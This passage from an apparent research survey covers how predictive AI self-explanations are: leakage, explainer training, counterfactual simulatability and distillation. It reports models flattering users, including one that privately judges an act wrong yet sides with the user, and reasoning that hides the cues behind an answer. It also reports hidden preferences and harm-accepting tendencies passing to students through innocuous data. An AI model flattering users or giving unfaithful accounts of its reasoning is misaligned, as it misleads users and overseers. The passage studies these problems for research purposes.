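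Three of the researchers then took T5's place on 600 examples. Their judgements of which explanations leaked correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but their judgements of whether a particular explanation helped correlated at only 0.29. When other people rated the explanations, leakage was a better predictor of a high rating than T5's accuracy was. People may prefer explanations that clearly support the answer.

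Pruthi and colleagues object that it is unclear how averaging the two groups solves the problem. The leaking cases still supply half of the score, and the score is undefined if every explanation leaks. It is also unstable when nearly all of them do. If 99 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, the adjusted score is 60 if the remaining explanation corrects T5's prediction, 10 if it leaves the prediction unchanged, and −40 if it makes a correct prediction wrong.

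Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, confirmed the weakness with explanations of correct answers on CommonsenseQA. Human explanations got an adjusted score of 0.365, sentences that merely combined the question with its answer got 0.425, and sentences that stated the answer outright got 0.506. Their alternative uses a small model to find the words that reveal the answer, creates versions of the explanation in which those words point to other answers, and trains the student to ignore such words. On this measure, human explanations scored 1.30, the combined sentences 0.325 and the sentences that stated the answer 0.025.

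Hase and colleagues also tried to train a model to write better explanations. Its training rewarded explanations that helped T5 when combined with the question, and penalised them for revealing the answer alone:

α × log P(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × log P(answer | explanation)

In one case this cut leakage from about 86% to 75%. But only one of the four changes in the adjusted score under the more stable training method was statistically significant.

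### Training the explainer so that students imitate better

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, train an explainer for the test that Pruthi and colleagues designed. The student gets no explanations during the test, so they don't need to penalize the explainer for leaking the answer. They note that in an earlier system that did give explanations during the test, the explainer sometimes learned to signal the answer by choosing particular punctuation marks or common words.

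The difficulty is that an explanation's value becomes clear only after a student has learned from it. This creates one optimisation problem inside another:

- Inner problem: find the student that minimises its mismatch with the teacher's answers + β × its mismatch with the teacher's highlights.
- Outer problem: find the explainer whose student has the smallest mismatch with the teacher's answers on other inputs, where it gets no highlights.

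Training a student fully for every possible explainer would take far too much computation, so Fernandes and colleagues alternate between training the student and adjusting the explainer. The student takes one training step using the current highlights. The program then computes a further trial step and calculates how a small change to the explainer would alter the student's match with the teacher after that step. It adjusts the explainer to improve that match, discards the trial step and repeats the process. The teacher's weights never change, because training could otherwise improve the student's score by making the teacher easier to predict without explaining it any better.

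The explainer itself is simple. The film-review teacher has 48 attention heads, each of which produces its own attention weights. The explainer learns how much each head should count towards the highlights and ignores many of them entirely. These are the students' simulation accuracies:

| Highlights | 500 reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.72 | 83.44 | 84.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.99 | 81.79 | 84.20 |
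| Attention, all heads equally | 83.00 | 85.72 | 90.08 |
| Attention, last layer only | 80.91 | 83.15 | 91.47 |
| Trained explainer | 91.48 | 92.56 | 92.84 |

With the trained explainer, 500 reviews were enough to match the best result any other method reached with 2,000. Part of this advantage may come from extra information, since the explainer's training also uses the teacher's answers to the inputs in the outer problem. But the explainer could pass on little of that information through 48 numbers.

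The gains were smaller on other tasks. In image classification, the trained explainer beat an unweighted average of all heads by at most 0.6 points. In a third task, the teacher rated the quality of translations, and the researchers measured the correlation between its ratings and the student's. After 4,200 examples, the correlation was 0.77 without highlights, 0.85 with a simple gradient method, and 0.86 with the trained explainer. After 8,400 examples, the gradient method did slightly better than the trained explainer.

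The trained highlights were also more like human ones, although the explainer was trained without any. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with human highlights on film reviews was 0.73, compared with 0.68 for an equal average of the heads and 0.53 for integrated gradients. Choosing the best single head using human highlights gave 0.75. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies a related idea to chain of thought, training a model to write reasoning that lets another model predict its answers.

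### A score that depends on the student

An explanation that helps one student may not help another, so the score depends on both the explanation and the student. Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over several kinds of student, amounts of data and ways of using the explanations. In their tests, the rankings of attribution methods had an average correlation of 0.52 (1 means identical rankings) across different students and learning methods. The correlation was 0.95 when they changed only the settings of one kind of student. The overall ranking is therefore fairly stable, but two methods with similar scores could easily change places.

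Results for integrated gradients show how much the experimental set-up can matter. Integrated gradients usually came near the top in Pruthi and colleagues' ranking, but in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 or 2,000 reviews, the student did worse with them than with no highlights. Fernandes and colleagues, who used the scores of all the words, suggest that the results may differ because Pruthi and colleagues kept only the top tenth of the words.

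Whether an explanation helps also depends on the student's ability. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so they helped weak predictors and misled strong ones.

A capable student may not need the explanations, because it can do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiments in *ConSim* with recent language models as students. They chose test cases so that the teacher was wrong on half of them, so a student that always answered correctly would match the teacher only 50% of the time. On several sets of texts, students that had seen only the task description and the category names matched the teacher more than 70% of the time, so they must have made many of the teacher's mistakes without having seen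 any of its answers. Explanations added only a little for three of the four students, and for Llama-3.1-8B the pattern was reversed.

*ConSim* tries to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that students have to learn from the examples and explanations. But Poché and colleagues found that telling students which category each label stood for then beat all the real explanation methods. This is leakage again, even though students saw no explanations for the test cases. The researchers recommend including these label names as a baseline explanation, using several students, and testing on a large share of the teacher's mistakes.

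### A copy of the teacher as the perfect explanation

Pruthi and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own method. A network's weights determine how it responds to any input, so a teacher could offer all its weights as the explanation. A student with the same design could then copy them and achieve perfect simulation accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues accept that this might be a reasonable explanation of a very simple model with few weights, but a person could learn almost nothing from a list of millions of numbers.

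They reply that they allow only explanations in a form people can understand, such as highlighted words, and that they include students with a different design from the teacher's, which can't use its weights directly. Varying the students prevents literal copying, but it doesn't ensure that an explanation makes sense to people. Pruthi and colleagues found that after 500 examples, a student given the teacher's full list of attention weights was 0.9 points more accurate than one given only the top tenth of the words. A person would probably find the full list harder to use.

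Restricting the form doesn't guarantee that people benefit either. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 people 40 film reviews with the teacher's verdicts and highlights, then asked them to predict its verdicts on 20 more without highlights. The teacher was wrong about half of the reviews, so people couldn't do well just by judging the reviews themselves. Those who had studied attention highlights were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME highlights and 75% for random ones. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the highlights that worked best for trained models also helped people.

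## Predicting a model's next answer from its explanation of the last

Without any training, a predictor can read a model's answer to one question and the explanation for it, then predict the model's answer to a related question. In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations could reduce predictors' errors by up to about a third on short, structured cases such as medical records. In August, Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations.

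### Why the test needs a second question

Suppose the bank's auditor wants to know whether the loan model would still reject the baker if she earned the same income from a salaried job. If the model's explanation is that self-employed income is too uncertain, a predictor will correctly expect it to approve her. If the explanation is that her debts are too high, the predictor will wrongly expect another rejection. Both explanations fit the original decision and would reveal it to the predictor, so only the predictor's answer to the new question distinguishes them.

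*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for explanations written in ordinary prose. The property it measures is called counterfactual simulatability. In one example, GPT-4's answer was that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca, and its explanation was that people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible and factually sound, but it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly there, and GPT-4 gave the opposite one.

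For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, using their own general knowledge to fill gaps. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because people know that pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks, so the researchers would discard the question about pigs and chopsticks. For the n questions that remain,

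precision = (1/n) Σ 1[answer implied by the explanation = model's actual answer]

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

If an explanation implies answers to five questions and the model gives four of those answers, the explanation's precision is 80%. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring words like "the". Two questions that share two of eight words have a similarity of 0.25. If the explanation covered only those two questions, its generality would be 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. An explanation that covers only near-identical questions has low generality, even if its precision is 100%.

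On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, the explanations had a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Chain-of-thought explanations did no better overall than post-hoc ones. The test could detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found an explanation. The plausibility ratings were noisy, but different people's ratings still correlated at 0.39, so noise alone can't account for the result. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour any easier to predict.

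Precision doesn't measure how much the explanation contributed, since someone who had seen only GPT-4's answer about the BLT might predict many of its related answers correctly. An explanation can also score well while covering very little, because precision excludes the questions it doesn't cover.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues had each predictor answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it, to find the simulation gain. A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so they divide by the largest possible improvement:

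normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.83, the normalised gain is 0.08/0.25, or 32%, which means the predictor makes 32% fewer errors. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction with the explanation, and a negative score means that explanations lowered accuracy. The measure becomes unstable when the predictor is already very accurate. For example, a 2-point rise from 0.95 to 0.97 gives a normalised gain of 40%.

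The questions came from seven datasets. Six contained records of people, such as hospital patients, employees or bank customers, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The model might predict, for example, whether an employee with a low salary, an entry-level job and three to five years at the company would leave soon. The new question described another real person whose record differed in at most two features. Using real records avoided the nonsensical cases that can arise when a program edits one feature at a time. In the seventh dataset, Moral Machines, the model had to choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

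There were 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset. Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered the questions and explained their answers. The five predictors were GPT-OSS-20B and four of the eighteen, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages. The last column is the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

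| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |

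Every model's explanations helped on average. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which did better than any of the much larger commercial models. Within the Qwen family, larger models' explanations helped more, but the commercial models showed no such trend. More reasoning before answering made little difference.

Much of the benefit of explanations came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the model to change its answer too often. When the model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. An explanation that names the decisive features can show that a change in some other feature won't matter. However, just telling the predictors that the model seldom changes its answer might have produced part of the same improvement.

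The models' randomness limited how well anyone could predict their answers, but it did not account for most of the prediction errors. A predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8%, more than twice the gain from the model's explanations.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. Across the ten models whose rates they list, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. Some of those predictions might have been wrong even without the explanation, so these figures don't measure how often the explanation caused the errors.

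In one Moral Machines question, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. A predictor that applied the stated principle would have expected the car to continue straight both times.

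The models seem to have had particular trouble describing how they used some features that were relevant to the task, and their misleading explanations did not mostly conceal social bias. When a model predicted a person's income, changes in education and occupation were more likely than other changes to produce a highly misleading case, while changes in race, sex or age were not. With breast cancer records, a change in radiation therapy made such cases 1.83 times as likely.

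These results are somewhat reassuring about tabular data, but they don't rule out hidden preferences like those Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions. Explanations gave a normalised gain of only 6.0% on Moral Machines, compared with 42.8% on a set of diabetes records. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on Moral Machines was −30.4%, so a predictor would have done better without its explanations.

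### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

Any reasonable explanation might help a predictor, even one from another model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If explanations only supply useful background, the replacements should help just as much.

Another model's explanations helped predict a model's answers almost as well as its own did. Average normalised gain ranged across model families from 30.2% to 35.9% with a model's own explanations, and from 28.0% to 33.2% with another model's. The advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from information that a different model could also provide.

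The remaining advantage must come from something the original model included about itself that an outsider could not work out from the answer alone, because the other model had seen the same question and given the same answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude emphasised the low salary, junior position, age and education. When the question was changed to give the employee more education and a longer time at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five predictors expected this after reading GPT-5.2's explanation, and none did after reading Claude's.

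Researchers call such an advantage privileged access. It could mean that a model can report on its own computation, but there are simpler possibilities. A model that reasons before answering can repeat part of that reasoning in its explanation. Mayne and colleagues note that the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, still had a small advantage. A model may also have stable opinions about what makes employees leave, which shape both its explanations and its answers. It could then describe itself fairly well by stating those opinions, without observing how it reached any particular answer.

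Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access in a different test. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data to predict how changes to a prompt would affect Qwen's behaviour, then did the same for Llama's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. The two findings are compatible, because Mayne and colleagues' outside models had only one answer to work from, while Karvonen and colleagues' had nearly 24,000 training examples. A model may start with some information about its own behaviour that another model can learn from enough examples.

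### Training a model to write more predictive reasoning

If a predictor can score explanations, a developer can use the scores in training. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts do this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. The method works as follows:

1. Create pairs of questions. In one version, a program adds a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and pairs it with the same question without the cue. In the other version, a language model writes a related question.
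2. Have the model answer both questions, with a chain of thought.
3. Show a predictor the first question with the model's chain of thought and answer, and have it predict the model's answer to the second. The chain passes if the prediction is right.
4. Have the model rewrite the chains that failed. If a cue affected its answer, the new chain should admit this. The program makes up to ten attempts, until the predictor succeeds.
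5. Train the model to write the passing chains and avoid the failing ones. Then return to step 2, for up to six rounds.

Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the training loss is

Loss = −R log P(passing chain and answer | question) − 0.4 R log(1 − P(failing chain and answer | question))

The weight R depends on whether seeing the chain changed the predictor's result, compared with seeing only the model's answer. This concentrates training on chains that help or mislead the predictor.

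For questions with cues, Hase and Potts don't use ordinary accuracy to measure success. One set of cues changed GPT-OSS-120B's answers only 16% of the time. A predictor that always said the cue had no effect would be 84% accurate without detecting anything. They therefore use the geometric mean of two rates:

score = √(share of affected answers identified × share of unaffected answers identified)

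A predictor that never detects an effect scores zero, and so does one that always reports an effect.

The headline improvement was about 35 points, with a range of 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor identified 12% of affected answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of unaffected cases. The model had learned to distinguish the two cases instead of attributing every answer to the cue. Prompting for more faithful reasoning was much less effective.

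In one example, a woman had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast, and the user suggested that this was morally acceptable. GPT-OSS-120B agreed both before and after training, but its reasoning mentioned that it was deferring to the user only after training. The trained model reasoned that the action was unacceptable but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The predictor could then tell that the model would answer differently without the user's opinion.

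Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points on the related questions written by a language model. Hase and Potts kept only questions for which the predictor and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the predictor couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. The chain of thought became somewhat more useful on two of the four datasets. On the other two, the improvement came because the model's answers had become easier to predict even without the chain.

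The training also worked poorly for dissuading cues, which count against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt marking one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on dissuading cues. Hase and Potts link this to the difficulty language models have had with negation. Improvements did not transfer between questions with cues and the more general related questions. The model seems to have learned to report certain kinds of influence, which could still be very useful to a developer who already knows what to look for.

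Direct rewriting took two hours to reach a score of 78% on multiple-choice questions with cues, while reinforcement learning without it took more than ten. Direct rewriting also scored higher with new cues, at 81% against about 67%.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) derives a training objective from the same idea, and illustrates why an explanation can be predictive even when the behaviour it describes is bad. A model that refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb", and no others, follows a crude rule. If the model describes that rule accurately, a developer can predict when it will refuse a harmless request or accept a dangerous one.

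### Odd behaviour in real conversations

With records and planted cues, researchers have a fairly clear idea of what might have affected the answer. Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for behaviour whose cause nobody knew beforehand, mostly in real conversations with chatbots. For their evaluation, they generated 30 responses to each prompt and had Claude Opus 4.6 flag anything unexpected. An agent then edited the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to find out what changed the behaviour.

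These experiments became questions for a predictor, which read the conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The true cases were edits that had changed it by at least 50 points, and the false cases were edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false cases were hard to rule out because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth testing.

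The researchers then also gave the predictors the model's own explanation. Without special training, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B produced explanations that did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

In one case from a related experiment, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone who used the stated reason to predict the model's choice would have expected the order to make no difference.

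Karvonen and colleagues also trained both models on the investigators' reports, which listed causes and the experiments that supported them. The trained models then gave confident but often wrong explanations, which helped weak predictors but made strong ones do worse than they did with the conversation alone.

A separate test, which planted a user's opinion in moral disputes, helps explain the harm. After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 82% of cases where it had not. Training had taught it to give that explanation whether or not it was true. The larger model did better, with rates of 61% and 31%.

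Training the models to answer yes-or-no questions about their own behaviour worked better. They learned to judge, about as accurately as Claude Opus 4.8, whether a given edit would affect their behaviour, and this ability carried over to new kinds of conversation. The investigations therefore contained information that the models could learn from. Open explanations are probably harder because the model has to find the cause itself, rather than judge one named in the question.

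The scores may also understate what the models learned. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a correct explanation may not address the particular edit in the question, and that a weak predictor may miss what the explanation implies. These problems would make good explanations less useful, but they don't explain why the trained models' explanations misled strong predictors.

### Confidence without much accuracy

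Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as language models. In a study from January, 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a StrategyQA question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

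The increase in accuracy is too small to show reliably that the explanations helped. The participants' comments suggest they did best when the explanation contained a rule they could apply to the follow-up. An explanation could also distract them. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Together with Chen and colleagues' finding about plausibility, these comments suggest that people can't easily tell which explanations will help them.

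Explanations helped language models more than they helped people on the same test, raising accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. But these models could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one's accuracy on yes-or-no questions was sometimes well below 50%. Part of the gain may therefore come from the models guessing more often.

### Why the results differ

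The kind of behaviour being explained probably matters most. A patient's record has a short list of labelled features, so an explanation that names the important ones is directly relevant to a question in which two of them change. In a long conversation, the cause may be a variable name or the order of a list, which an explanation would not normally mention. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, while Mayne and colleagues sampled ordinary cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this difference in tasks as a possible reason for the conflicting results.

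Mayne and colleagues' other experiments support this account. Explanations helped less as the second record became less like the first. On written questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, the normalised gain was only 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The gains of 30% or more may therefore be typical of familiar tabular tasks rather than of explanations in general.

The content of the explanation also has to be relevant to the next question. Hong and Roth's June study of reading comprehension used two questions about the same passage. Chains of thought raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4. Quoting the sentence that most influenced the model's first answer, as measured by an attribution method, raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word barely helped. Chains of thought may have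 helped largely because they repeated or interpreted parts of the passage that also mattered for the second question.

That would explain why chains of thought have no consistent advantage in other studies. They were no better than post-hoc explanations in Chen and colleagues' experiments or in Hong and Roth's January study. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' explanations for the user were more useful than their reasoning traces, though the explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722. The same idea also fits the results of exchanging explanations between models. In Hong and Roth's June study, Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions by 24.0 points for its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers, so most of what the reasoning contained was not specific to Llama.

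Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between predictors. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker predictors by 11 to 12 points, but raised that of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by only about 5. The stronger predictors had less room to improve, but their gains were still smaller after normalising for this, at about 23% compared with 33% to 36%. A strong predictor may already infer much of what the explanation contains. It may also answer the question itself instead of simulating the model, and Poché and colleagues found evidence of this when the task was easy. Predictor strength can't explain all of the August result, though, because untrained explanations didn't help the weak predictors either.

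## When better task performance and better prediction of the teacher come apart

An explanation can make a student more accurate without making it better at predicting the teacher, and the reverse also happens. On a given set of questions, the two scores can differ only where the teacher is wrong, so they will be close when the teacher is very accurate. Experiments from 2026 also suggest that some apparent gains in prediction come from predictors solving the task themselves, or from students picking up a teacher's habits from text that doesn't explain those habits.

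### How far apart the scores can be

Suppose a program scores a student's answers against both the true answers and the teacher's answers. The two scores can differ only on questions the teacher gets wrong, because there the student can earn a mark for being right or for making the same mistake, but not both.

Let c be the share of all questions on which the teacher is wrong and the student is right, and m the share on which both give the same wrong answer. The questions that the teacher gets right add equally to both scores, so

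accuracy − agreement = c − m

Neither c nor m can be larger than the teacher's error rate, so the two scores can't differ by more than that rate. The scores are always within 2 percentage points of each other if the teacher is right 98% of the time, but they can be 20 points apart if it is right 80% of the time.

Here are two students that answer 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the teacher gets 80 right:

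| Student | Right where the teacher is right | Right where the teacher is wrong | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 88% | 84% |
| B | 74 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 76% | 92% |

If a student and the teacher both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. Student A therefore matches the teacher on 84 questions (76 + 8) and student B on 92 (74 + 18). A is the better choice for getting right answers, and B is better for predicting the teacher. B matches the teacher more often overall only because it repeats more of the teacher's mistakes, since A matches slightly more often on the other 80 questions.

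An explanation's effect on a student's accuracy can differ from its effect on the student's agreement with the teacher by up to twice the teacher's error rate. If the teacher gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, a student that gets all 100 right agrees with it on 80. If an explanation then makes the student copy all 20 mistakes, the student's accuracy falls from 100% to 80% while its agreement rises from 80% to 100%, so the two changes differ by 40 points.

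These limits apply to a student that gives one set of answers. A capable model can also give two, one to solve the task and one to predict the teacher. If it knew that the bank's loan model rejects self-employed applicants, it could approve the baker and still predict that the bank's model would reject her. Its accuracy on the task would then not limit how often its predictions match the teacher's answers.

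### Accurate students that look like good copies

A student can agree with an accurate teacher simply because both are often right. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three models that have never learned from one another and are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of questions, while the middle one agrees with it on at least 70%. Someone who looked only at agreement might conclude that the middle model was a better copy of the strongest, although neither is a copy.

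A student that outperforms its teacher does not copy it perfectly. The student that Ho and colleagues trained on date questions scored 84% and its teacher 74%, so the two must have disagreed on at least a tenth of the questions.

Stanton and colleagues measured students' accuracy and their agreement with the teacher in image classification, where the students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of explanations. When the student had the same design as its teacher, training on more images increased agreement but lowered accuracy on new photographs. When the teacher combined the predictions of three networks, more images increased agreement and slightly raised accuracy. Copying the teacher more closely can therefore improve accuracy when the teacher is much better than the student, but reduce it otherwise.

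Results for language models are harder to interpret. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared students' performance with their agreement with the teacher on six sets of arithmetic problems. All six correlations were negative, and two were statistically significant (−0.63 and −0.37). Ramesh and colleagues take this to mean that effective students depart from their teachers. However, "performance" in their neighbouring analyses means the improvement from distillation. If it means the same here, the correlations may partly reflect students that already agreed with the teacher and had little left to gain, and they don't show that more accurate students agreed with the teacher less.

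A student's agreement with its teacher can rise while the student gets worse. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that start repeating themselves during on-policy distillation. With the repeated text in its context, the teacher also assigns a higher probability to further repetition, so the two models' predictions converge. The paper reports that sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63, without any improvement in the student's reasoning.

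### Four effects an explanation can have

The loan model can illustrate each combination with invented numbers. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants have salaries, and the model judges all 80 correctly. The other 20 are self-employed and meet the bank's rule, but the model rejects them all. Before reading any explanation, a student judges 60 of the salaried applicants correctly and approves 10 of the self-employed. The table shows how the student might do after reading one explanation.

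| Explanation | Salaried applicants judged correctly | Self-employed applicants approved | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 70% | 70% |
| Approve if debt payments are under 40% of income | 76 | 10 | 86% | 86% |
| Treat income from a business like a salary | 60 | 18 | 78% | 62% |
| The model rejects self-employed applicants | 60 | 2 | 62% | 78% |
| The decision took the whole application into account | 60 | 10 | 70% | 70% |

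The 40% rule helps with both the task and predicting the model, because the model follows it for most people. The advice about business income helps only with the task, and the warning about self-employed applicants helps only with prediction. The remark about the whole application helps with neither, because it could accompany any decision.

Real explanations often combine these effects. An explanation that contained both the 40% rule and the advice about business income would raise accuracy to 94% and agreement to 78%. The effect also depends on the student, since a student that already applied the 40% rule would gain nothing from reading it.

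Hong and Roth's June 2026 study of reading comprehension contains similar cases. The predictor, which they call the judge, was GPT-5-mini. One follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would answer 1890. When given the model's reasoning, which was that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That also seems to be the right response, so the reasoning helped with both prediction and task performance.

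Another question asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. The model's reasoning described how Kusala died after a banquet with Tugh Temür, supposedly poisoned by El Temür. If so, the victim was Kusala, and the question has no answer. After reading the reasoning, the judge predicted that the model would decline to answer, but the model had answered "El Temür". Hong and Roth count this explanation as harmful. It did make the prediction worse, but it seems to have led the judge to the right answer.

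In Hase and Potts's doughnut case, the trained model wrote that it was adjusting its verdict to suit the user. This explanation helps a reader predict what the model would say to someone else, but doesn't help them judge whether eating the doughnut was acceptable. Some of Hong and Roth's explanations help with neither. One says only that the most important word for the model's prediction was "Arthur". Explanations of this kind changed the judge's accuracy by between −1.1 and 0.6 points.

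Few experiments score the same answers for both task performance and prediction of the teacher. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does so with people who look at a classifier's explanation and choose a species of bird. Each choice is scored once against the true species and once against the classifier's answer. When the classifier is wrong, a participant who chooses the same species has predicted its answer but misidentified the bird.

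### Students that grow more like a teacher without an explanation

A student can become more like its teacher even when the training text explains nothing. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated and extended the experiment. They told a teacher in its prompt that it loved pandas, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A program discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists, without the prompt about pandas, and asked it to name its favourite animal.

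The student often named the teacher's favourite, although the effect varied a lot and sometimes reversed. It was stronger for politicians than for animals. When the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen2.5-7B student named him in about 78% of its responses, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. A reader would find nothing about the preference in the numbers, and a simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is guessing.

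After training, this student would match its teacher's answers about politicians much more often because it now has the same preference, but it hasn't learned why the teacher gives those answers. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the training text explained anything.

The effect is also fragile. Ministral 8B showed almost none of it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they changed all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its responses when its prompt included the standard introduction used in training, but in only 12.9% without it.

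Pruthi and colleagues compare students trained with and without explanations. If the explanations in such a comparison are written rationales, the student that gets them sees much more of the teacher's text, and some of its gain could come from habits it picked up from that text. This is less likely with their explanations, which are highlighted words, because the teacher doesn't write any new text.

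Something similar can happen in ordinary rationale distillation, even between different families of models. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to favour its goal and another to avoid harming people, using 22 scenarios in which the model had to choose between the two. Both versions then answered the same science, mathematics and knowledge questions with written reasoning, and Tang and Yen trained students on only the correct responses. They then tested the students on new scenarios in which the students could avoid a risk to people by giving up some progress toward their goal.

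| Student | Teacher | Avoided the harmful action | Correct answers to new science and mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-avoiding | 51.5% | 64.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-avoiding | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 57.9% |

The two Granite students were equally accurate, but one avoided harm almost twice as often. The limit on the gap between accuracy and agreement doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when both scores come from the same questions. Every response in the training data was correct, so discarding wrong answers didn't prevent the transfer.

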